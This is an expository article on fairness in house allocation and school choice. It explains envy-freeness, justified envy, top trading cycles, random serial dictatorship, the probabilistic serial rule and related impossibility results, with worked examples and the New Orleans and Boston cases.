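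Testing for envy requires only each agent's own ranking, so nobody has to weigh one agent's pleasure against another's disappointment. Some other fairness tests need more information. *On the Complexity of Fair House Allocation* (Kamiyama, Manurangsi and Suksompong, 2021) also considers equitability, which requires all agents to value their own houses equally. A housing office can't check that from rankings alone.

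When goods are divisible, an allocation can be both efficient and envy-free under standard assumptions. If everyone starts with an equal share of every good and trades at market prices, they all have the same budget, so anyone who preferred another person's bundle could have bought it. Trade also makes the outcome efficient. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin took up the idea in 1981. His ideal of equality of resources relies heavily on the no-envy test, according to an *Editors' Note* to a later essay by Varian. By 1994 the subject had its own survey, *Envy-Freeness and Distributive Justice*.

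The argument fails for houses. If two agents with equal budgets both want house a most, either both can afford it or neither can. Only one can have it, and the other will envy whoever gets it.

### Removing envy with money

Economists first avoided this problem by allowing payments. In 1983, Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that an efficient and envy-free outcome exists if enough money can compensate any agent for receiving one house instead of another.

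Suppose agent 1 values house a at €100 and house b at €40, and agent 2 values them at €70 and €30. Agent 1 takes a and pays agent 2 an amount t. Agent 1 doesn't envy agent 2 if 100 − t ≥ 40 + t, or t ≤ €30. Agent 2 doesn't envy agent 1 if 30 + t ≥ 70 − t, or t ≥ €20. Any payment between €20 and €30 therefore removes all envy.

No payment works if the agents swap houses. Agent 1 would need at least €60 − €30 = €30 to give up a, but agent 2 would pay at most €20 for it. The first assignment works because its total value is higher, €130 rather than €110. The same is true for any number of agents. If each payment stays with its house, reassigning the houses doesn't change the sum of the payments. So when every agent likes their own house and payment at least as much as any other house and its payment, no reassignment can raise the total value of the houses to the agents.

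The sums needed to prevent envy can be large. If everyone values one house at V and the others at nothing, each agent who misses out must end up with V more in cash than the agent who gets it. Eric Maskin proved in 1987 that an efficient, envy-free outcome exists if the n agents have more than (n − 1)V between them, where V is the largest difference in value between two houses for any agent. In 1991, Ahmet Alkan, Gabrielle Demange and David Gale, who had devised top trading cycles, showed that enough money can always remove envy, even if some of the objects are burdens.

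Freedom from envy doesn't guarantee truthful reports, however. In the example, suppose the office always sets the payment halfway between the lowest and highest amounts that remove envy. Honest reports lead to a payment of €25. If agent 1 claims that house a is worth only €90, the upper limit falls to €25 and the payment to €22.50.

### Priorities and justified envy

Public schools usually can't sell places to the highest bidder, but they often have reasons to favour some applicants. A school district may give a student priority at a school because a sibling goes there or because they live nearby. A student's envy is justified if they prefer another school to their own and someone with lower priority has a place there. If everyone at that school has higher priority than the student, the district can explain why the student missed out.

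Michel Balinski and Tayfun Sönmez studied this standard in 1999, and Abdulkadiroǧlu and Sönmez applied it to public school assignment in *School choice* (2003). They examined existing plans, including those in Boston, Columbus, Minneapolis and Seattle, and found serious flaws that led dissatisfied parents to appeal. They proposed replacing these plans with either Gale and Shapley's deferred acceptance, in which students propose and schools choose by priority, or a version of top trading cycles for schools.

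In this version, students point to schools instead of owners, and each school points to the remaining student with the highest priority there. Abdulkadiroglu, Che and colleagues (2017), in *Minimizing Justified Envy in School Choice*, give an example with three students and three schools, each with one place:

| Student | Ranking | School | Priority order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, A, C | A | 1, 3, 2 |
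| 2 | A, B, C | B | 2, 3, 1 |
| 3 | A, B, C | C | 3, 2, 1 |

Student 1 points to school B, which points to student 2, who points to school A, which points back to student 1. Students 1 and 2 trade their priorities and both get their favourite school, leaving student 3 with C. But student 3 prefers both A and B to C, and has higher priority at A than student 2 and higher priority at B than student 1. Student 3's envy of students 1 and 2 is therefore justified.

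Under deferred acceptance, students 2 and 3 both apply to A, which keeps student 3. Student 2 then takes student 1's place at B, and student 1 takes student 3's place at A. B rejects student 3, who still ends up at C. Nobody has justified envy, but students 1 and 2 would both like to swap schools.

No assignment in this example is both efficient and free of justified envy. To avoid justified envy, student 1 must get A or B, because they have top priority at A. Student 2 must also get A or B, because they have top priority at B. That leaves C for student 3. Student 1 then can't have B and student 2 can't have A, because student 3 has higher priority than they do at those schools. The only assignment left is the one from deferred acceptance, which is inefficient. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) states Balinski and Sönmez's general result that no rule is always both efficient and free of justified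 envy when there are at least two colleges and three students, and priorities may differ between colleges.

A district therefore has to decide what its priorities mean. If they work like property, students 1 and 2 may trade them, just as owners trade houses. If they are meant to settle who gets a contested place, student 3 has a legitimate complaint. Boston faced this choice between 2003 and 2005. A task force first recommended top trading cycles, but the city chose deferred acceptance. The final report objected that trading "shifts the emphasis onto the priority" and away from the city's reasons for granting it.

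### New Orleans adopts and drops top trading cycles

New Orleans made the opposite choice in 2012. Its Recovery School District, which ran or oversaw most of the city's schools after Hurricane Katrina, introduced a single application system called OneApp for 13 district-run and 60 charter schools. Officials gave priority to siblings, students from closing schools and students who lived nearby. They knew they had to choose between efficiency and eliminating justified envy, and adopted top trading cycles because they wanted as many students as possible to get their first choice.

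The district switched to deferred acceptance after one year. Abdulkadiroglu and colleagues report three reasons:

- The district wanted more schools to join, including some that hold auditions for music, arts and athletics. These schools might try to recruit a student they preferred to one the system had assigned them.
- Staff found it hard to explain why one child had got a place and another had not. Under deferred acceptance, they could say that everyone admitted to the school had higher priority.
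- OneApp began to include private schools that accepted state vouchers, and Louisiana's education department thought justified envy might lead to legal challenges.

Abdulkadiroǧlu, Che and colleagues (2020) used real applications and priorities to simulate the assignments that different rules would have produced, in *Efficiency, Justified Envy, and Incentives in Priority-Based Matching*. They drew 100 lotteries to break ties in priority. The table gives averages per grade, with 1,196 applicants in New Orleans and 1,893 in Boston. The number of cases counts a student once for every lower-priority student they envy.

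| City and outcome | Top trading cycles | Serial dictatorship | Deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans: first choice | 772 | 777 | 762 |
| New Orleans: students with justified envy | 158 | 213 | 0 |
| New Orleans: cases of justified envy | 1,111 | 6,546 | 0 |
| Boston: first choice | 1,240 | 1,236 | 1,227 |
| Boston: students with justified envy | 129 | 280 | 0 |
| Boston: cases of justified envy | 768 | 3,650 | 0 |

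In New Orleans, deferred acceptance would have given only ten fewer students their first choice than top trading cycles, while eliminating justified envy for 158. Top trading cycles therefore brought little gain in efficiency there to offset the justified envy. The same was true in Boston, though the two rules differ more in New York City.

Abdulkadiroǧlu and colleagues knew of no other place that had used top trading cycles. But France now uses a version to assign primary school teachers, according to *Top Trading Cycles in Large Markets* (Che and Tercieux, 2026).

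### The least justified envy an efficient rule can have

The simulations are consistent with a theorem by Abdulkadiroǧlu and colleagues, who proved that when each school has one place, no efficient and strategyproof rule has less justified envy than top trading cycles. They define one rule as having less justified envy than another if every student who has justified envy over a school under the first rule also has it under the second, and the reverse isn't always true.

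The proof resembles that of Ma's theorem, with priorities in place of endowments. Suppose another efficient and strategyproof rule never creates justified envy that top trading cycles avoids, but sometimes produces a different assignment. Consider the first cycle whose members don't all get the same schools under both rules, and a student in it who gets a worse school under the other rule. Now suppose this student's first choice is the school they get from top trading cycles and their second choice is the school that pointed to them.

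Top trading cycles still gives the student their first choice, so they have no justified envy, and the other rule must leave them with none either. The student has higher priority at their second choice than anyone else still waiting, so the other rule must give them one of their top two schools. It can't give them the first, because they would then have gained by submitting this list originally. They therefore get the second, which top trading cycles would have given to another member of the cycle. That student doesn't get their first choice either, and we can repeat the argument for them and so on around the cycle. Every member ends up with their second choice, so the other rule is inefficient, because a trade would give them all their first.

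Ma's theorem follows if each owner has top priority for their own house and everyone else is tied below the owner. Justified envy then arises only when an owner gets a house worse than their own, so an allocation avoids it exactly when it is individually rational.

The theorem doesn't imply that top trading cycles has the fewest cases of justified envy, because two rules may each create cases that the other avoids. For the same reason, other efficient and strategyproof rules may also be minimal. But serial dictatorship generally isn't minimal, and neither is any version of top trading cycles that replaces the true priorities with different ones fixed in advance.

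Strategyproofness also matters. Suppose student 1 in the example ranks the schools B, C, A instead. Giving C to student 1, B to student 2 and A to student 3 is now efficient and creates no justified envy, but top trading cycles still makes the same assignment. A rule that made this exception and otherwise followed top trading cycles would not be strategyproof, because student 1 could get B by submitting the original list.

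The theorem doesn't extend to schools with several places. Suppose school A has two places and school B has one. Students 1 and 3 prefer B, and student 2 prefers A. The priority order is 1, 2, 3 at A and 2, 3, 1 at B. Top trading cycles lets students 1 and 2 trade, so student 1 gets B, and student 3, who has higher priority there, has justified envy. But student 2 had high enough priority to get a place at A without trading. If student 2 had done so, student 3 would have got B and student 1 the other place at A. That assignment is efficient and creates no justified envy.

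Even the minimum amount of justified envy can be high. Che and Tercieux studied markets with n agents and n objects in which all preferences and priorities are random. As n grows, the share of envy that is justified becomes the same under top trading cycles as under random serial dictatorship, which ignores priorities. Priorities protect against justified envy only when an agent points to an object that points straight back, because the agent then has the highest priority of everyone remaining. On average, at most two objects per round are assigned this way, and the number of rounds grows more slowly than n. Almost everyone in a large market therefore gets an object by trading, regardless of their own priority for it. This result doesn't apply when there are many copies of each object, as with large schools, where top trading cycles creates much less justified envy than random serial dictatorship,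 as it did in the New Orleans and Boston simulations.

### Plain envy without money

If the housing office has no reason to favour one agent over another, it can't dismiss any envy as unjustified. But eliminating all envy is very hard without money or spare houses. Kamiyama and colleagues point out that when there are as many houses as agents, an agent is free of envy only if they get one of their favourite houses. With strict preferences, an envy-free assignment therefore exists only if every agent has a different favourite.

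Two papers made the question more interesting. In 2018, Aurélie Beynier and colleagues assumed that agents envy only people they know. In 2019, Jiarui Gan, Warut Suksompong and Alexandros Voudouris allowed spare houses and found a fast way to tell whether an envy-free assignment exists. Spare houses help because the office can leave a house empty if giving it to anyone would make others envious.

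Much of the work that followed is about how quickly a computer can find an assignment with as few envious agents, or as little total envy, as possible. Researchers also have to rule out trivial solutions, because nobody envies anyone if nobody gets a house. *The Degree of Fairness in Efficient House Allocation* (Hosseini, Kumar and Roy, 2024) therefore combines measures of envy with measures of efficiency, such as the number of agents who get a house or the total value they place on the houses they get.

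### Did the whole field change direction?

Hosseini, Kumar and Roy write that at first "the focus was on finding efficient and strategyproof allocations", citing Roth's 1982 paper, and that algorithms became more common "as the focus shifted towards fair allocations". *Graphical House Allocation* (Hosseini, Payan and colleagues, 2023) likewise says that early work concentrated on the core and strategyproofness and later work explored fairness. *Fair Societies* (Hosseini, Roy and Sethia, 2025) calls fairness in house allocation "more recent" and lists Beynier and colleagues' work among the first to explore it.

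That account leaves out much of the economics. Svensson's paper on envy and money appeared only a year after Roth's theorem. His paper on strategyproof rules, which Hosseini, Payan and colleagues cite as an example of early work, appeared 16 years after the one on envy. Economists also studied envy in lotteries long before 2018, and work on justified envy dates from 1999.

Researchers also still study strategyproofness. Several 2026 papers look for new conditions that single out top trading cycles, which is strategyproof, and one by Che and Tercieux examines how fair the rule is. *Very Justified Envy* (2026) cites six papers since 2020 on how much justified envy efficient rules create. It examines whether, among efficient and strategyproof rules, top trading cycles also minimises the most serious cases, in which the envious agent has much higher priority.

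Roth's theorem also assumes that each agent already owns a house, whereas most recent papers on envy are about houses that nobody owns. If every agent, including agent 1, likes agent 1's house best, individual rationality requires that agent 1 keep it, even though all the others will envy agent 1.

The shift to envy occurred in one part of the literature, which studies final assignments of houses that nobody owns, without money or priorities. Kamiyama and colleagues say that researchers had "typically" studied such problems in terms of efficiency and strategyproofness. Since 2018, many computer scientists have studied envy instead. Most of them take the agents' preferences as known, so they don't ask whether agents would report them truthfully. Shende and Purohit, however, require lotteries to be both strategyproof and envy-free. They found that with three or more agents, no such rule can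 give everyone their favourite house whenever all the favourites are different.

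## Can a lottery be strategyproof and envy-free?

When there are as many houses as agents and two agents share a favourite, at least one of them will envy whoever gets it. A lottery can't prevent this, but it can give agents chances that nobody envies before the draw. The simplest example is equal division, which gives each of n agents a 1/n chance of each house. The housing office ignores the agents' reported preferences, so nobody can gain by lying, but two agents may end up with each other's favourite.

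A rule that uses the agents' rankings can do better, but not by much if it has to be both strategyproof and envy-free. Suppose all n agents have different favourites, so the office could give everyone their favourite. Equal division gives each agent their favourite with probability 1/n. A strategyproof and envy-free rule that always assigns every house can't guarantee more than 2/n.

### Comparing chances

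An agent's ranking of houses doesn't always determine which of two lotteries they prefer. An agent who ranks the houses a, b, c might prefer getting b for certain or a coin toss between a and c, depending on how much they value each house. Economists therefore count one lottery as at least as good as another only if it gives the agent at least as high a chance of their first choice, at least as high a chance of one of their top two, and so on down the ranking. The first lottery then has at least as high an average value as the second for any house values that fit the agent's ranking.

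A rule for lotteries is strategyproof if reporting truthfully always gives an agent a lottery at least as good, in this sense, as lying would. It is envy-free if each agent's lottery is at least as good, by that agent's own ranking, as everyone else's.

### Random serial dictatorship

Random serial dictatorship draws an order of the agents uniformly at random and lets them choose houses in that order. It is strategyproof because no agent can do better than reporting truthfully, whatever the order. It is also ex-post efficient, meaning that every assignment it might produce is Pareto efficient. It satisfies equal treatment of equals, so agents with the same ranking have the same chance of getting each house. This is because two such agents exchange houses if they exchange places in the order, and both orders are equally likely.

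*Random Serial Dictatorship is √2-Envy-Free* (Connor, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2026) uses an example with three agents. Agent 1 ranks the houses a, b, c; agent 2 ranks them b, a, c; and agent 3 ranks them a, c, b.

| Order of choice | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Agent 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | a | b | c |
| 1, 3, 2 | a | b | c |
| 2, 1, 3 | a | b | c |
| 2, 3, 1 | c | b | a |
| 3, 1, 2 | b | c | a |
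| 3, 2, 1 | c | b | a |

Agent 1 gets a with probability 1/2, b with probability 1/6 and c with probability 1/3. Agent 2 gets b with probability 5/6 and c with probability 1/6. Agent 3 gets a or c, each with probability 1/2.

The agents have the same chances if the office hands out the houses at random and then runs top trading cycles, as Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez proved and Donald Knuth found independently. In the example, there are six ways to hand out the houses. If agent 1 starts with c, agent 2 with a and agent 3 with b, then agents 2 and 3 swap and agent 1 keeps c. Three of the six ways lead to the first assignment in the table, two lead to the assignment that gives agent 1 house c, and one leads to the assignment that gives agent 1 house b. The six orders produce the same counts.

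Basteck (2025), in *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule*, explains why the two procedures agree. Basteck calls a rule probabilistically monotonic if an assignment never becomes less likely when agents change their rankings without moving any new house above the one it gives them. Random serial dictatorship is the only probabilistically monotonic rule that is ex-post efficient and treats equals equally. If top trading cycles selects an assignment from given endowments, it still selects that assignment after such a change. Drawing the endowments at random therefore gives a probabilistically monotonic rule, which can only be random serial dictatorship.

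The same argument applies to hierarchical exchange and to trading cycles with brokers. If the office draws at random which agent plays which role, each of these rules gives the same chances as random serial dictatorship, as Sophie Bade proved in 2020. So an authority that wants to treat everyone alike gains nothing by randomising these more elaborate rules.

### Is there another rule with the same properties?

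In 2001, Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin proved that, with three agents and three houses, random serial dictatorship is the only rule that is strategyproof and ex-post efficient and treats equals equally. Whether this holds for larger numbers remained open until Basteck and Ehlers (2025), in *On (constrained) efficiency of strategy-proof random assignment*, showed that it doesn't. Other rules have the same three properties but give agents different chances than random serial dictatorship does.

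Ben Zaquen and Holzman (2026), in *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness*, found exactly when such alternatives exist. With as many houses as agents, random serial dictatorship is the only efficient, symmetric and strategyproof rule for up to four agents, but not for five or more. To build an alternative, they start with a deterministic rule that becomes random serial dictatorship when the office draws the agents' roles at random. They change its outcomes for a few sets of rankings, keeping it efficient and strategyproof, and then draw the roles at random again.

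These alternatives could be useful if they gave agents better houses. According to Basteck, the rule that Basteck and Ehlers constructed does so on average for some sets of rankings. But Basteck and Ehlers also proved that no strategyproof and boundedly invariant rule gives every agent chances at least as good as random serial dictatorship does, unless the two rules always give the same chances. A rule is boundedly invariant if nobody's chance of getting a house changes when an agent reorders only the houses they rank below that house.

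Random serial dictatorship becomes unique again under stricter conditions, such as Basteck's monotonicity condition or Li's obvious strategyproofness. It is obviously strategyproof when agents choose in turn, but not when they submit lists. Pycia and Troyan (2024), in *The Random Priority Mechanism is Uniquely Simple, Efficient, and Fair*, proved that no other rule is efficient, symmetric and obviously strategyproof.

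### Why one agent can envy another

Random serial dictatorship treats equals equally, but it isn't envy-free. In the example, agent 1 gets one of their top two houses with probability 4/6, while agent 2 gets one of those houses with probability 5/6. Suppose agent 1 values a at 100, b at 90 and c at 0. Agent 1's own chances have an expected value of (3 × 100 + 90)/6 = 65, but agent 1 would value agent 2's chances at (5 × 90)/6 = 75. With c at 0, agent 1 envies agent 2 whenever b is worth more than three-quarters as much as a.

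Bogomolnaia and Moulin pointed this out in 2001, yet Connor and colleagues found that many researchers still assumed the opposite. The same mistake appeared in ChatGPT's answers in early 2025 and, until recently, on Wikipedia. The mistaken argument starts from the fact that everyone has the same chance of each place in the order. If agent 1 preferred agent 2's chances at the houses, the argument goes, agent 1 could submit agent 2's ranking to get them. Since the rule is strategyproof, this can't help, so agent 1 must have no reason for envy.

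The flaw is that submitting agent 2's ranking doesn't give agent 1 the chances agent 2 had. If both rank the houses b, a, c, they compete for b, and each gets it only half the time. Agent 2 had a 5/6 chance of b because agent 1 ranked a first.

The orders 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1 show how the envy arises. In the first, agent 1 takes a, so agent 3 settles for c, and agent 2 still gets b, the house it would have picked first. In the second, agent 2 takes b, which agent 3 doesn't want anyway, so agent 3 takes a and leaves agent 1 with only c, which it doesn't want.

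### How large the envy can be

Connor and colleagues measure envy by a ratio: the average value to one agent of another's chances, divided by the value of their own. Let agent 1 value a at 1, b at 1 − ε and c at 0, where ε is a small number. The ratio is then

[5(1 − ε)/6] ÷ [(4 − ε)/6] = (5 − 5ε)/(4 − ε),

which approaches 5/4 as ε approaches 0.

Such a ratio makes sense only if a value of zero has a fixed meaning, such as having no house. With values of 100, 90 and 0, the ratio is 75/65, or about 1.15. Adding 100 to all three values doesn't change which lotteries agent 1 prefers, but it lowers the ratio to 175/165, or about 1.06.

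To prove that the ratio never exceeds 2, pair each order in which agent 1 comes before agent 2 with the order in which the two swap places. Let v be agent 1's value for the house agent 1 gets in the first order.

- In the first order, agent 1 could have taken the house that agent 2 gets later, so that house is worth at most v to agent 1.
- In the second order, agent 2 chooses from the same houses that agent 1 had in the first. Agent 2's house is therefore again worth at most v to agent 1.

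Over the two orders, agent 1 values agent 2's houses at no more than 2v in total and its own houses at v or more. The same holds for every pair of orders, so it also holds on average.

This argument gives too high a limit, because it allows for agent 1 getting nothing of value in every order in which they come second. Connor and colleagues proved that the exact limit is √2, or about 1.41. They fix the order of all the other agents and vary only the places of agents 1 and 2. First suppose that the others choose without these two. Let xₖ be the value to agent 1 of their favourite house among those left after k choices, and let yₖ be the value of their second favourite. Neither value can rise as k increases.

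Now consider an earlier place, after i of the other agents, and a later place, after j of them. If agent 1 has the earlier place, they get a house worth xᵢ, and agent 2's house is worth at most xⱼ to them. If agent 2 has the earlier place, there are two possibilities:

- Agent 2 takes the house that agent 1 would have taken there. Over the two orders, agent 1's houses are then worth at least as much to them as agent 2's, so this pair of orders creates no envy.
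- Agent 2 takes a different house, worth at most yᵢ to agent 1. Agent 1 later gets a house worth at least yⱼ.

In the second case, agent 2's two houses are worth at most yᵢ + xⱼ to agent 1, and agent 1's own are worth at least xᵢ + yⱼ. Agent 2's houses are therefore worth at most (xⱼ − yⱼ) − (xᵢ − yᵢ) more to agent 1 than agent 1's own. Envy can arise only if the gap between agent 1's favourite and second favourite is wider later in the order than earlier, as when two good houses remain at first but only one later.

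Adding up all pairs of places gives an upper limit on the ratio. Connor and colleagues show that this limit is highest when agent 1 values every house at either 0 or 1. Let p be the number of places at which two good houses would remain, divided by the number at which at least one would. The ratio is then at most

1 + 2p(1 − p)/(1 + p²),

which is highest at p = √2 − 1, or about 0.41, where it equals √2.

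Michal Feldman and colleagues had already found examples that come arbitrarily close to √2, and Connor and colleagues simplified them. Suppose there are 102 agents, 41 houses of type a, one house of type b and 60 of type c. Agents 1 and 2 value a and b almost equally and c not at all, but agent 1 slightly prefers a and agent 2 slightly prefers b. The other 100 agents rank a first, c second and b last. Agent 1 then gets an a or b house about 58% of the time and agent 2 about 82% of the time, a ratio of 1.41.

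### Dividing houses by simultaneous eating

In 2001, Bogomolnaia and Moulin proposed an envy-free alternative, the probabilistic serial rule. It treats each house as a cake, and every agent eats at a rate of one cake per hour. All agents start together, each on their favourite house. When a house runs out, the agents eating it move on to their favourite among those left. After an hour, all the houses are gone, and each agent's chance of getting a house is the share of it they ate. A theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann guarantees that some lottery over assignments gives everyone exactly these chances.

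In the three-agent example, agents 1 and 3 start on a, and agent 2 starts on b. After 30 minutes, a is gone. Agent 1 joins agent 2 in eating the remaining half of b, which lasts until minute 45, while agent 3 moves on to c. All three then finish c together. Agent 1 has eaten half of a and a quarter each of b and c. Agent 2 has eaten three-quarters of b and a quarter of c, and agent 3 has eaten half each of a and c. Agents 1 and 2 have the same chance of getting a or b, so agent 1 no longer has any reason for envy.

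The rule is envy-free in general because each agent always eats its best available house. For any k, an agent eats only its top k houses until the last of them runs out. Everyone eats at the same speed, so nobody else can have eaten more of these houses by then.

The probabilistic serial rule is also more efficient than random serial dictatorship. Suppose agents 1 and 2 rank four houses in the order a, b, c, d, and agents 3 and 4 rank them in the order b, a, d, c.

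| Rule | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| Probabilistic serial | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

Every agent prefers the second row. Under random serial dictatorship, agent 1 sometimes gets b because agent 2 has taken a, and agent 3 sometimes gets a because agent 4 has taken b. These outcomes occur under different orderings of the agents, so each final assignment is efficient and no two agents would both want to swap after the draw. Before the draw, however, agents 1 and 3 would both benefit from trading agent 1's chance of b for agent 3's chance of a. A rule is ordinally efficient if it leaves no such improvement, whether the trade involves two houses or more. The probabilistic serial rule is ordinally efficient.

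But the rule isn't strategyproof. In the three-agent example, suppose agent 2 falsely ranks the houses a, b, c. All three agents now start on a and eat a third of it each. Agents 1 and 2 then share b equally, and everyone finishes on c. Agent 2's chance of b falls from 3/4 to 1/2, but they gain a 1/3 chance of a, and their chance of c falls from 1/4 to 1/6. If agent 2 values b at 100, a at 90 and c at 0, the lie raises their average value from 75 to 80. The lie works because b is still available after a runs out, but if agent 2 starts with b, the other agents finish a first.

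The lie doesn't help every agent with agent 2's ranking. If a were worth less than three-quarters as much as b, agent 2 would do better to tell the truth. Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that no lie helps an agent under every set of values that fits their ranking. To find a lie that helps, agents need to know how much they value each house and roughly what the others will report.

Yeon-Koo Che and Fuhito Kojima proved in 2010 that the chances the two rules give each person converge as the number of copies of each type of house grows. In a large dormitory with a handful of room types, random serial dictatorship therefore causes little envy, and people gain little by lying under the probabilistic serial rule. This doesn't help if the houses all differ. Manea showed in *Asymptotic ordinal inefficiency of random serial dictatorship* (2009) that, as the number of types grows, the share of cases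 in which random serial dictatorship is ordinally efficient falls towards zero.

### What no rule can achieve

Random serial dictatorship is strategyproof and the probabilistic serial rule is envy-free, but neither has both properties. A series of theorems shows that no rule can combine all the advantages of the two.

The earliest result concerns rules that ask agents for numerical values. Hylland and Zeckhauser proposed giving every agent the same budget of artificial money to spend on chances of getting each house. The outcome is efficient and envy-free, judged by the reported values, but agents can gain by misreporting them. Lin Zhou proved in 1990 that no strategyproof rule can both be efficient in this sense and treat equals equally.

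Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved a similar result for rankings. With four or more agents, no strategyproof rule is ordinally efficient and treats equals equally. Random serial dictatorship meets all three conditions if ordinal efficiency is weakened to ex-post efficiency.

Strengthening the fairness condition to envy-freeness brings the impossibility back. In *Fairness and Efficiency in a Random Assignment* (2014, final version 2017), Nesterov showed that with three or more agents, no strategyproof and envy-free rule is even ex-post efficient. Neither this theorem nor Bogomolnaia and Moulin's implies the other, because Nesterov's uses a stronger fairness condition and theirs a stronger efficiency condition.

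Shende and Purohit then weakened the efficiency condition much further. They require only that each agent get their favourite for certain when all the favourites are different, and they allow any degree of inefficiency otherwise. Basteck and Ehlers (2021), in *Strategy-Proof and Envy-Free Random Assignment*, independently studied the same condition, which they call unanimity. Both pairs proved that, with three or more agents, no strategyproof and envy-free rule satisfies it. Nesterov's theorem follows, because every ex-post efficient rule satisfies unanimity.

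Shende and Purohit's proof for three agents uses two facts:

- If an agent swaps two neighbouring houses in their ranking, a strategyproof rule can change their chances of only those two houses. Any other change would make lying profitable for an agent with one ranking or the other.
- If two agents rank the same house first, an envy-free rule must give them equal chances of it. The same is true if they both rank it last.

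Suppose a rule meets all three conditions. The table follows it through six sets of reports.

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | What the rule must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c | b, a, c | c, a, b | All favourites differ, so everyone gets theirs. |
| 2 | a, b, c | a, b, c | c, a, b | Agent 2 has swapped a and b, so their chance of c is still 0. Agent 1 has the same ranking, so their chance is also 0. Each gets a or b with probability 1/2. |
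| 3 | a, b, c | a, c, b | c, a, b | Agent 2's chance of a is still 1/2, and agent 1's must equal it. Agents 2 and 3 have the same chance of b; call it y. That leaves agent 1 with a chance of 1 − 2y of b and 2y − 1/2 of c. |
| 4 | b, a, c | a, c, b | c, a, b | All favourites differ, so everyone gets theirs. Agent 1 has only swapped a and b since step 3, so their chance of c was 0 there too. Hence y = 1/4. |
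| 5 | a, b, c | a, c, b | a, c, b | Agent 3 has swapped a and c since step 3, so their chance of b is still 1/4, and so is agent 2's. Everyone has a 1/3 chance of a. That leaves agent 1 with a 1/2 chance of b and a 1/6 chance of c. |
| 6 | b, a, c | a, c, b | a, c, b | Agent 3 has swapped a and c since step 4, so their chance of b is still 0, and so is agent 2's. Agent 1 must therefore get b for certain. |

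Step 6 contradicts step 5. Agent 1 only swaps a and b between these steps, so their chance of getting c should still be 1/6, but an agent who is certain to get b has no chance of getting c. Shende and Purohit extend the result to more than three agents by showing that a suitable rule for a larger number would yield one for three.

They also proved that if a strategyproof and envy-free rule for three agents treats all houses alike, it cannot guarantee any agent a particular house, whatever preferences the agents report.

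All three conditions are necessary for the contradiction. Equal division fails only unanimity, and random serial dictatorship fails only envy-freeness. Basteck and Ehlers mention a rule that fails only strategyproofness. It gives everyone their favourite if all the favourites differ, and otherwise uses equal division. An agent who shares a favourite with someone else can gain by naming a house that nobody else ranks first. If all the reported favourites then differ, the agent gets that house for certain instead of a 1/n chance of each house.

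### The best guarantee is 2/n

No strategyproof and envy-free rule can guarantee everyone their favourite house, even when the favourites all differ. Basteck and Ehlers proved that the highest probability such a rule can guarantee each agent in that case is 2/n, where n is the number of agents. Their result assumes that there are as many houses as agents, with at least three of each, that agents have strict preferences and accept any house, and that every agent always gets a house.

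Even when one agent ranks a house first and everyone else ranks it last, a strategyproof and envy-free rule for n agents can't guarantee that agent the house with a probability above 2/n. This limit is about 67% with three agents, 20% with ten, and 2% with a hundred. Random serial dictatorship guarantees 100% in the same situation.

One simple rule reaches the limit. The office draws one agent at random, who takes their favourite house, and the other agents draw lots for the rest. Basteck and Ehlers call this "Random-Dictatorship-cum-Equal-Division". If nobody else ranks an agent's favourite first, the agent can get it in two ways. With probability 1/n, they are the one who chooses. Otherwise, someone else takes a different house, and the agent wins their favourite in the draw with probability 1/(n − 1). The total is

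1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × (1/(n − 1)) = 2/n.

The rule therefore doubles the 1/n chance that equal division gives.

The rule is strategyproof because an agent's report matters only if the office draws them, and they then get the house they ranked first. It is also envy-free. Two agents with the same favourite have identical chances of getting each house. If their favourites differ, each agent's chance of getting their own favourite is 1/(n − 1) higher than the other agent's chance of getting that house, and their chances of getting any other house are equal. Each therefore prefers their own lottery.

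The following table shows what each rule does in the three-agent example:

| Rule | Agent 1 (a, b, c) | Agent 2 (b, a, c) | Agent 3 (a, c, b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | a 1/2, b 1/6, c 1/3 | b 5/6, c 1/6 | a 1/2, c 1/2 |
| Probabilistic serial | a 1/2, b 1/4, c 1/4 | b 3/4, c 1/4 | a 1/2, c 1/2 |
| One agent chooses, the rest draw lots | a 1/2, b 1/6, c 1/3 | b 2/3, c 1/3 | a 1/2, b 1/6, c 1/3 |
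| Equal division | 1/3 each | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |

Agent 1 envies agent 2 under random serial dictatorship but not under the rule in the third row, although agent 1's own chances are the same under both. The envy disappears only because agent 2 is worse off. Agent 3 is worse off too, because agents 2 and 3 sometimes draw c and b, respectively, and would both rather swap. Basteck and Ehlers show that random serial dictatorship always gives every agent chances at least as good as this rule does, so nobody benefits from the removal of envy, and they call this "a rather unsatisfactory solution".

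Basteck and Ehlers proved that, with three agents, this is the only strategyproof and envy-free rule that always assigns every house and never produces an assignment that all three agents would like to change. With more agents, other rules may also reach 2/n, but none can exceed it.

A rule can exceed 2/n if it sometimes leaves agents without a house. For three agents, Basteck and Ehlers constructed a strategyproof and envy-free rule that gives everyone their favourite with probability 5/6 when all the favourites differ. But each agent gets nothing with probability 1/6, whatever the agents report. A more complicated rule raises the 5/6 to 17/18 and also guarantees an agent at least a 17/18 chance of getting a house that they rank first and the others rank last. No rule can guarantee more than 17/18 in both situations. The best possible guarantee never rises as the number of agents grows,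 so a small amount of waste can't bring it close to 100% in larger markets. Basteck and Ehlers don't determine how far above 2/n it could be.

### Trading chances in pairs

Shende and Purohit looked for strategyproof and envy-free rules by starting from equal division and letting agents exchange chances of getting houses. In their pairwise exchange rules, each pair of agents makes a trade that depends only on those two agents' rankings, and all the trades happen at once. Two agents with the same ranking trade nothing.

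Basteck and Ehlers's rule is a pairwise exchange rule. Whenever two agents have different favourites, each gives the other a 1/(n(n − 1)) chance of the other's favourite. In the three-agent example, this chance is 1/6. Agent 2 trades with both of the others, so agent 2's chance of b rises from 1/3 to 2/3 and their chance of a falls from 1/3 to 0. Agents 1 and 3 have the same favourite and don't trade with each other. No pairwise exchange rule can allow larger trades, because an agent who traded with all n − 1 others could then have to give away more than the 1/n chance of a house they started with.

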